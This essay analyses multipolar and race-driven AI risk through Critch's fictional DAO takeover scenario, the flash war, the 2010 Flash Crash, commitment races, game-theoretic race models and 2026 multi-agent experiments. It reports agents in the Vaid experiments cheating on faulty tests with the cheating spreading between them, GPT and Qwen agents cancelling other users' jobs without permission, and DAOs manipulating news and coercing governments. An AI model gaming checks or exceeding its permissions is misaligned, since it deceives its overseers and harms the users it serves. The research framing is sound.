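*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a fast version of the Production Web, which lets readers check whether the argument works on a short timescale. A fictional company launches a digital currency and free software for building decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). These are programs that look for profitable deals between companies, negotiate them by email and take a cut. Their goals are close to maximizing production and trade, but nobody can read the exact goals from the software.

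| Date in the story | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | Developers launch five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60 | Software |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can predict human institutions very reliably, and some run AI research | AI progress and computing power |
| Day 150 | DAOs have deals with almost every major company | Human consent |
| By month 6 | Work begins on mines and well-defended industrial sites | Permits and equipment |
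| Months 6–12 | One DAO builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day | Land, labor and materials |
| Start of year two | Nuclear-armed states agree to give up their weapons | Consent, or threats |
| The following months | Three DAOs cover the Earth with factories | Technology that nobody has |

The first two months are easy to believe. Day 90 is believable if the software is good enough, although it requires much progress in a short time. Day 150 is harder to believe, because a company whose board meets once a quarter will have met only once or twice by then. The company might let a DAO arrange small purchases without asking the board, but it would probably not restructure itself around one.

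Critch's labor figures for the houses are consistent. Critch imagines 100,000 carpenters in teams of ten, each team finishing a house in six hours with robots' help. Working one shift a day, they would build 10,000 houses a day, which Critch says is roughly how fast the world's cities were already building. But the project then grows tenfold within months, so the supply of timber, pipes, cement and building land would have to grow enormously too.

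In the last stage, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of resources. If none shut down, the number of factories multiplies by six each day. Starting from a single one-hectare factory, they would cover all the land on Earth in just over 13 days. If each took a year to produce five more, this would take just over 13 years. The speed therefore depends almost entirely on whether a factory can be assembled in six hours.

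A more plausible schedule would keep roughly the first 100 days and spread the rest over several years. People could still lose control well before there were enough machines to replace them. DAOs could buy existing mines and factories much faster than anyone could build new ones, and some of them run anonymous news sites that shape what people think of them. Governments in the story respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs appear to be doing good. But in year two, armed drones visit heads of state to encourage them to disarm, and by then the story has become one about a takeover by force.

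### The flash war

A war can be much faster than an economic transformation if the weapons already exist. Critch tells two versions of a story about a flash war, in which a false alarm sets off all-out retaliation and everyone dies. In one, the AI warning systems retaliate automatically. In the other, teams of people monitor the systems under public orders to retaliate if they see an attack, and a malfunction misinforms one team.

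Human monitors are useful only if they can doubt what they are told. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board, persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. Public orders to retaliate make a threat more believable, but they also discourage this kind of hesitation.

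Such hesitation can greatly reduce the risk of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a serious false alarm each year. If every alarm leads to war, the chance of a war within 50 years is about 39%. If people keep nine out of ten alarms from leading to war, it falls to about 5%.

More reliable detection would also help, as Critch accepts, though the two countries would still be relying on threats. The flash war is a good example of a structural failure that doesn't require a gradual takeoff. It requires two hostile states, but they don't have to be AI developers, and the AI doesn't have to be superhuman. The weakest assumption is that governments would give up the chance to think before responding, even though responding to a false alarm would kill them too. They might still do it if they feared that waiting would leave them unable to retaliate.

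### The 2010 Flash Crash

Financial markets have already had a small failure of this kind. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studies trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and quotes the official investigation at length. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

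This design was dangerous because high volume does not always mean many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing contracts back and forth. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its lowest point, the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%.

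An automatic five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The market then reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave people time to place orders and led to the recovery. The company has an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it.

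Other markets had no such pause, and some got worse while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In June, regulators approved a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

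Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. They and the other short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Each program could behave as usual while the market broke down. But the crash was only partly structural, because a single seller might have prevented it by using a better program.

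The example is also encouraging in some ways, because people had chosen the rule in advance, so nobody had to understand the crash within five seconds. But the pause worked because one exchange could stop everyone at once, and nobody can do that for two hostile states. Deaths in a war are also irreversible, unlike a fall in prices.

### Committing too early

Some structural failures need hardly any rounds of interaction. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent makes threats when they are likely to work and gives in to threats it believes, which rewards whoever commits first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw theirs away at the same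 moment, they crash.

An agent has a reason to commit before it understands the situation, because if it takes time to learn about its rival, the rival may commit first. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but disagree about what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

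These rules can give quite different answers. Suppose two systems, A and B, are dividing 100 units of a resource. A can use all of it, B can use only 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A gets about 67 and B about 33, so each receives two-thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's example, the two systems meet many years after they commit, and then become locked in a war.

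For Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on which one learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. The problem therefore doesn't require a slow takeoff, but it does require more than one powerful agent. It doesn't require misalignment either, since both systems could be faithfully serving their owners.

One objection is that a highly intelligent system would see the danger and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes systems to commit while they are less knowledgeable and less wise than they will be later. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be more prone to both, because they could bind themselves by changing their own code and might care less about their reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding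 might prevent some of these disasters, but the rivals would first have to accept it.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

In late 2026, several experiments tested how current AI agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. Their instructions were to report such problems and not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

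Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

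This is good evidence that bad behavior can spread between AI agents within a few rounds. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the agents had no market share to lose and were mostly copying a method that worked. The cheating did not always last. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Behavior also depended on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

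*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

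The teams' software caught a much smaller share of cases than the single agents' software, about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. The main reason seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent looks after its own part and leaves the safety of the whole system to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for less in a second task, recommending news articles. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document.

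These agents had no rivals, so a group of AI agents can fail in this way even if one company owns them all. A world with a single leading developer may still contain millions of AI agents. But a single owner can appoint a safety lead if it knows it needs one.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents serving different people in 77 scenarios where the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. When users shared a computing budget, one Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each user had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could talk to each other and 7% if they couldn't. Larger groups often did worse because fewer agents took part. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to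 10% in groups of sixteen.

GPT and Qwen agents often interfered with their rivals by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The runs with such interference usually had better overall results. The problem seems to be that most agents wait for another to start, rather than that they all move too fast. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

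Small simulations like these can show that a mechanism exists and that testing agents one at a time may miss it. They are much weaker evidence of how likely the mechanism is to cause a catastrophe. The experimenters chose impossible tests and conflicting goals because these were likely to cause trouble. The agents could not buy a factory or fire a weapon, and no angry public could shut them down. The runs were also too short to show whether small lapses would build up over thousands of rounds.

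Many of the failures became much smaller after experimenters added a warning, a leader or better instructions, which suggests that the failures are not deeply built into the models. But the experimenters could make these changes because they controlled the whole group. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, a group that forms by itself may have no leader to appoint. Rival companies and states are often in this position.

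### Could AI systems coordinate better than people?

Future AI systems may be much better than humans at coordination. A program might be able to prove that it will keep an agreement, perhaps by showing a rival its code, which human ministers can rarely do. If these systems serve their owners, they could negotiate an end to a race faster than human diplomats. This would strengthen Carl Shulman's argument that a few governments with honest AI advisers could agree to slow down.

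Good coordination between AI systems that don't serve people would be much worse for people. In the flash economy, the three DAOs covering the Earth with factories agree to divide it into sectors rather than fight over it. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* treats cooperation and conflict between several superintelligences as different ways a multipolar future could go. For humans, though, a group of superintelligences that cooperated against them would be much like a single hostile one, so what had looked like a coordination problem would be mainly an alignment problem.

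Today's agents are not close to this. Being identical can even hinder coordination, because identical agents may all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide up their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number. The fix is simple, but the need for it suggests that copies of one model do not coordinate automatically.

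It is also unclear whether coordination improves as models become more capable. In the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, separate Opus 5 agents achieved 47% of what a single Opus 5 agent did, compared with 38% for the weaker Sonnet 5. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

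The risk of structural failure depends largely on whether AI systems become good at cooperating before they lock themselves into conflicting demands. The period in which they act much faster than people but can't yet cooperate reliably may be short, and a fast takeoff could make it shorter. But at one round of interaction an hour, even a month allows about 720 rounds, as many as firms that revise their strategy every quarter would get through in 180 years.

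## Can a race cause catastrophe when the winner takes everything?

A winner-take-all contest ends once somebody wins. That would end most displacement stories early, because they need firms and states to keep competing for years. It weakens the race account much less, because there the harm comes from what developers do while they are still racing. If a laboratory skips its safety tests to beat a rival and then releases a dangerous system, the system can still cause harm even if the rival has since dropped out.

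*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model that many later papers extend or respond to. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be so powerful that only the winner's system matters.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a *capability*, which measures how good it is at building AI before any decision about safety. It then chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk directly, because the losers never finish building their AI.

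A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds another's victory. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

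Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can concede or undercut. If it concedes, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ. Undercutting gains nothing if

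s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, and it can't have more than 1. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e),

which is the result in the paper. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get the same formula as a special case of a more general model. They also give the follower's choice, which is (1 − e)s when the gap is smaller than e. At that level the two scores are equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. The follower doesn't have to win to make the leader reckless.

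With a gap of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Probability of catastrophe | Follower's payoff if it concedes | Most it could get by undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the teams might have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of success instead of none. So the leader cuts its precautions and the follower cuts further, until the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the follower's is zero. Either team alone would have taken full precautions.

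The risk depends heavily on enmity. When enmity rises from 0.2 to 1, the same two teams with the same technology go from no risk to an 80% risk. The model gives no way to measure enmity, but Emery-Xu and colleagues trace it to two sources. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may give its owner so much power that losing is dangerous even if relations are fairly good. In the second case, enmity rises with the size of the prize, because losing is worse when the winner takes more.

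A company that counts only its own profits and expects none if it comes second has an enmity of 1, even if it has nothing against its competitor. Its managers and engineers would presumably rather see a competitor succeed than die in a disaster, so their own enmity should be much lower. The model implies far less risk if these people decide based on their own preferences.

It is also doubtful that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, pointed out that teams need some kinds of safety just to make their systems work in the real world. Suppose only precautions beyond the first 0.6 of safety slow a team down. No team then gains by going below 0.6. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the risk falls from 80% to 20%. This may not help with the most worrying failures,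 because customers are much less likely to notice a system that would behave badly only in rare circumstances than one that makes obvious mistakes.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners. With n teams that all know one another's capabilities, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If μ is no greater than e, the average risk is therefore

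1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

For μ = 1 and e = 1, this gives 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the second-place team is more likely to be close to the leader when there are more teams.

The paper also considers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. The second case sounds odd, but in 2013 it seemed close to the real situation, since people knew what resources they had without knowing how hard AI would be to build. The paper's formulas give these average risks:

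| μ | Enmity | Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and μ. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also drop their precautions if they are nearly level, but teams that are far apart can be more cautious, which helps most when enmity is low.

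More teams usually means more danger, but adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a larger field is less likely to contain only weak teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on the two scores and on the *decisiveness* of the race, m:

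probability that team 1 wins = 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant rather than enmity, and the lead is team 1's score minus team 2's. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, and a chance of over 99% if m is 50. The original model is the limit as m grows without bound.

Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a developer's chance of winning by more. It also changes the effect of information. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The risk also rises if the loser can cause a disaster too, because each side then benefits less from its own caution.

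Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that states expecting rapid progress will see a race as more decisive. If they are right, expecting a fast takeoff could make a race more dangerous before any takeoff happens.

### Rivals before the finish, one winner after it

The original model doesn't include time or intermediate stages of progress. Its equilibrium depends on the gap between the teams and on enmity, so it would be the same whether they were ten years from the finish or ten weeks. A race could therefore be this dangerous even if capabilities jumped from harmless to overwhelming in a single step, as long as the teams knew the step was coming and could skip precautions to reach it first.

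The model also doesn't require a multipolar world after the race. One team wins, and the others have to live with the result. Their fear of that result drives the risk, so the race is more dangerous when the winner takes everything. The model does require at least one close rival before the finish. If the leader's gap over the next team is at least as large as the enmity between teams, the leader takes full precautions and the risk disappears.

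So the race account can hold even if takeoff is fast and the outcome is unipolar. But the model is much weaker evidence that competition is the *main* danger, because it assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its system completely safe. A team without rivals always does this, so every disaster in the model comes from rivalry. A real developer without rivals might still fail to understand its own system.

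A lone developer might also knowingly accept some risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and finds that they never stop development earlier than a monopolist would. The monopolist weighs extra profits against the risk of a disaster that would end them, and it doesn't generally choose zero risk. Competition is therefore responsible only for the risk beyond what a monopolist would accept.

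### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds time to the race by dividing it into rounds. In every round, two teams share the income from their current AI products, and the first to complete the last round also wins a large prize. A safe team pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids the cost and moves faster. However, the unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and if regulators catch it, it earns nothing that round.

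Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well. Their simulated population has 100 members. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

A race is "short" here if the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is large compared with the income from each round. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so finishing first is nearly all that matters. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 per round, so teams care about steady income.

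The results for a short race are easy to derive if one ignores that income. Let p be the probability that an always-unsafe team suffers a setback, and let v be its speed. Two unsafe teams finish v times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so everyone does better by being safe if (1 − p)v < 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v.

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Because of this advantage, safe behavior spreads through the population only if

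p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, teams would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they end up unsafe. With more than two teams, the upper threshold rises, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins. Teams that copy their opponent's last move don't change the thresholds in a short race, because by the time they see that the other team is unsafe and can respond, they are already behind.

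In long races, safe teams usually do better, and if setbacks are unlikely, teams may even be more cautious than would be best for their combined income.

This counts somewhat against the suspicion that structural failure needs a gradual takeoff, since competition overwhelms caution in the short race rather than the long one. But a round is a step of development, not a fixed number of months, so a decade-long race for an enormous prize could count as short, while a fast race in which every intermediate product earned a fortune could count as long. Han and colleagues also treat the goal as a single race, though they acknowledge that general AI would probably require solving several problems at different speeds.

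### Followers who are behind but not out

In the Armstrong model, widening the gap between the best two teams never makes the race less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by letting the racers wait and learn. Two states start with different levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, and each has some chance of moving up a level in every period. At the highest level, the technology is completely safe. The states can use the technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state can also use a weaker version than it could build, which is safer but less likely to win.

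The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the danger depends on whether the follower is willing to gamble. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the risk is lower than in a close race. If enmity is high and the follower has a reasonable chance with the technology it already has, it gambles. This is especially dangerous because the follower understands that technology poorly, so the risk falls if it catches up and can compete with a version it understands.

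Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result both when technological progress is slow enough and when it is fast enough, so the result does not depend on slow progress. However, it requires that the follower still has a chance of winning, so a leader who can finish before the follower can act would avoid the problem.

They also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is low and using the most powerful version available carries a 25% risk of disaster each time, so neither side uses it. If safety research reduces the risk to 15%, both sides use it at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements then reduce the total risk, because both sides are already using the most powerful version at every stage. Safety research can therefore still be useful, but the trade-off between safety and speed is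 less simple than it seems. When enmity is higher, states are already willing to use riskier versions, so improvements are more likely to help.

Some experimental evidence supports the danger from followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices in a game much like that of Han and colleagues. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the winner gets a prize of 100. Two players who are always safe expect to earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each if they avoid a setback. With a setback risk of 30%, the unsafe pair's average falls to about 48, but a player whose opponent is safe still does better by being unsafe. If the risk is between about 52% and 92%, a player does best by matching the opponent's choice. Being safe is always better only if the risk is above 92%.

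*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with frontier language models in a game of the same kind and finds that the models follow more extreme policies. Neither game puts the players in real danger, and a setback harms only the player who took the risk. The games are better evidence about how people respond to being behind than about what a government would do if everyone's survival were at stake.

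### Misjudging the rival and the prize

Racers can behave dangerously even when they misjudge the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how, in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the United States was behind, and estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

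The first atomic bomb is a more ambiguous case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some physicists remained worried until after the first test. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the project went ahead so quickly, but Germany had surrendered before the test in July 1945. The project had enough momentum to keep taking risks without the rival that had justified them, which a model in which all recklessness comes from close competitors can't explain.

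People can misjudge the prize too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for a national race to AGI, meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. It assumes that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who this is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, which they illustrate with these payoffs:

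| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this table leaves out much of the harm that racing can do to the racer. Racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, and it gives rivals a reason to start a war before they lose. The two authors also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Suppose these considerations reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival who holds back, and the dilemma becomes a problem of trust. The two authors accept that racing might still make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a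 country can influence what its opponent does.

This is a good argument against racing, but a weaker one against the race *account*, which is about what people will do, not what they should do. A government that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will behave as though its enmity were high. More generally, the published version of *To Regulate or Not* argues that believing in a race can make it real. Correcting the mistake would reduce the danger, though, and may be easier than changing what governments want.

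### Would a worse catastrophe stop the race?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that when everyone would share the disaster and the winner takes everything, competitors may not hold back, however bad the possible disaster is.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with cost D. A state can deploy first, with the same risk, or wait. Let W be the value of winning and L the value of losing. Deploying is worth

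(1 − p)W − pD,

and waiting is worth

(1 − p)L − pD.

The term pD is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and the state deploys whenever winning is better than losing. With a 30% risk of catastrophe, a prize of 100, nothing for the loser and a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe, deploying is worth −230 and waiting is worth −300. If neither side deployed, both would get 0. Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse wouldn't change the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

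The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway and on the two deployments being equally risky. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the choice is between −230 and 0, and the state should wait. If rushing raised the risk from 30% to 40%, it would add 0.1 × D to the state's expected losses, and the state would wait if D were large enough. Tan says the model describes a race that is already under way, and contrasts it with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on whether to start one. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

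Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. Sharing works like reducing enmity in the Armstrong model, because developers have less to fear from losing if the loser gets something. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends that model to study promises to share the prize. Liability is harder to rely on because nobody could collect damages after an extinction, though Tan argues that it could still deter developers beforehand.

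In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion about large dangers. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, while the firms' maximum speed is 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

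If the danger beyond the safe level is a constant risk per unit of time, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these are 0.5 and 1. When the risk is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 1, the safe pace is still stable, but racing forever is not.

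Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will start racing too. The original Armstrong model can't represent this, since its teams choose once and never respond. Tan's states could respond, but a state that has already lost has no way to punish the winner. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning, and neither ever wins outright. Their result is therefore encouraging about the period before anyone is close to a decisive win, but less informative about the last few weeks before one.

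Faster AI progress makes their kind of cooperation harder. Suppose the firms' maximum speed doubles while safety research and the risk per unit of time stay the same. Racing now brings in more profit, so the thresholds in the example rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 1 to 3. A risk of 0.8 was enough to support a safe pace before, but it no longer is. If faster progress also raised the risk, that would work against this effect.

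The other difficulty is secrecy, since firms often have internal models more advanced than their public ones. When the danger is in the middle range, a safe pace may hold only if rivals see new models soon enough. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-month delay hides as much progress as two and a half years used to bring.

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that can't rejoin the race once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. Both race until disaster in every equilibrium if they think it too likely that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help at first, because it can tempt each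 firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

Rivals may also be able to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a model in which the follower sometimes agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize is large, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

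### A race through takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) applies these ideas to takeoff. It models three laboratories that already have AI capable of automating machine-learning engineering and are racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake.

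In the main version, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same share of computing power for capability research at every laboratory, chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan's formula implies that this rule would cut the share from 50% to about 0.06%, and progress would continue mainly because total computing power keeps growing. Such a rule would be extremely hard to negotiate.

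The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario, so the model is not evidence that laboratories will race this fast. Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until racing at this pace became the laboratories' best choice, and the useful result is how strong the competition had to be. Laboratories also race because they are impatient and each bears only part of the danger it creates, but at the assumed pace these motives explain less than a tenth of their willingness to take risks to finish earlier.

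Gan then asked how much of the extra risk from racing would disappear without the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of it. The contest accounts for less if each laboratory first has to bear the full danger it creates. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures support the view that competition can be a major cause of danger during takeoff, but they measure only its share of the extra risk from racing. They don't compare it with the difficulty of making AI safe, which Gan builds into the assumed hazards.

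More safety research doesn't replace slowing down in this model. If every laboratory had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, compared with 5% in the main version, the risk from racing would still be about 54%. One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. If all the laboratories published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, they would publish after delays and keep some of their work secret.

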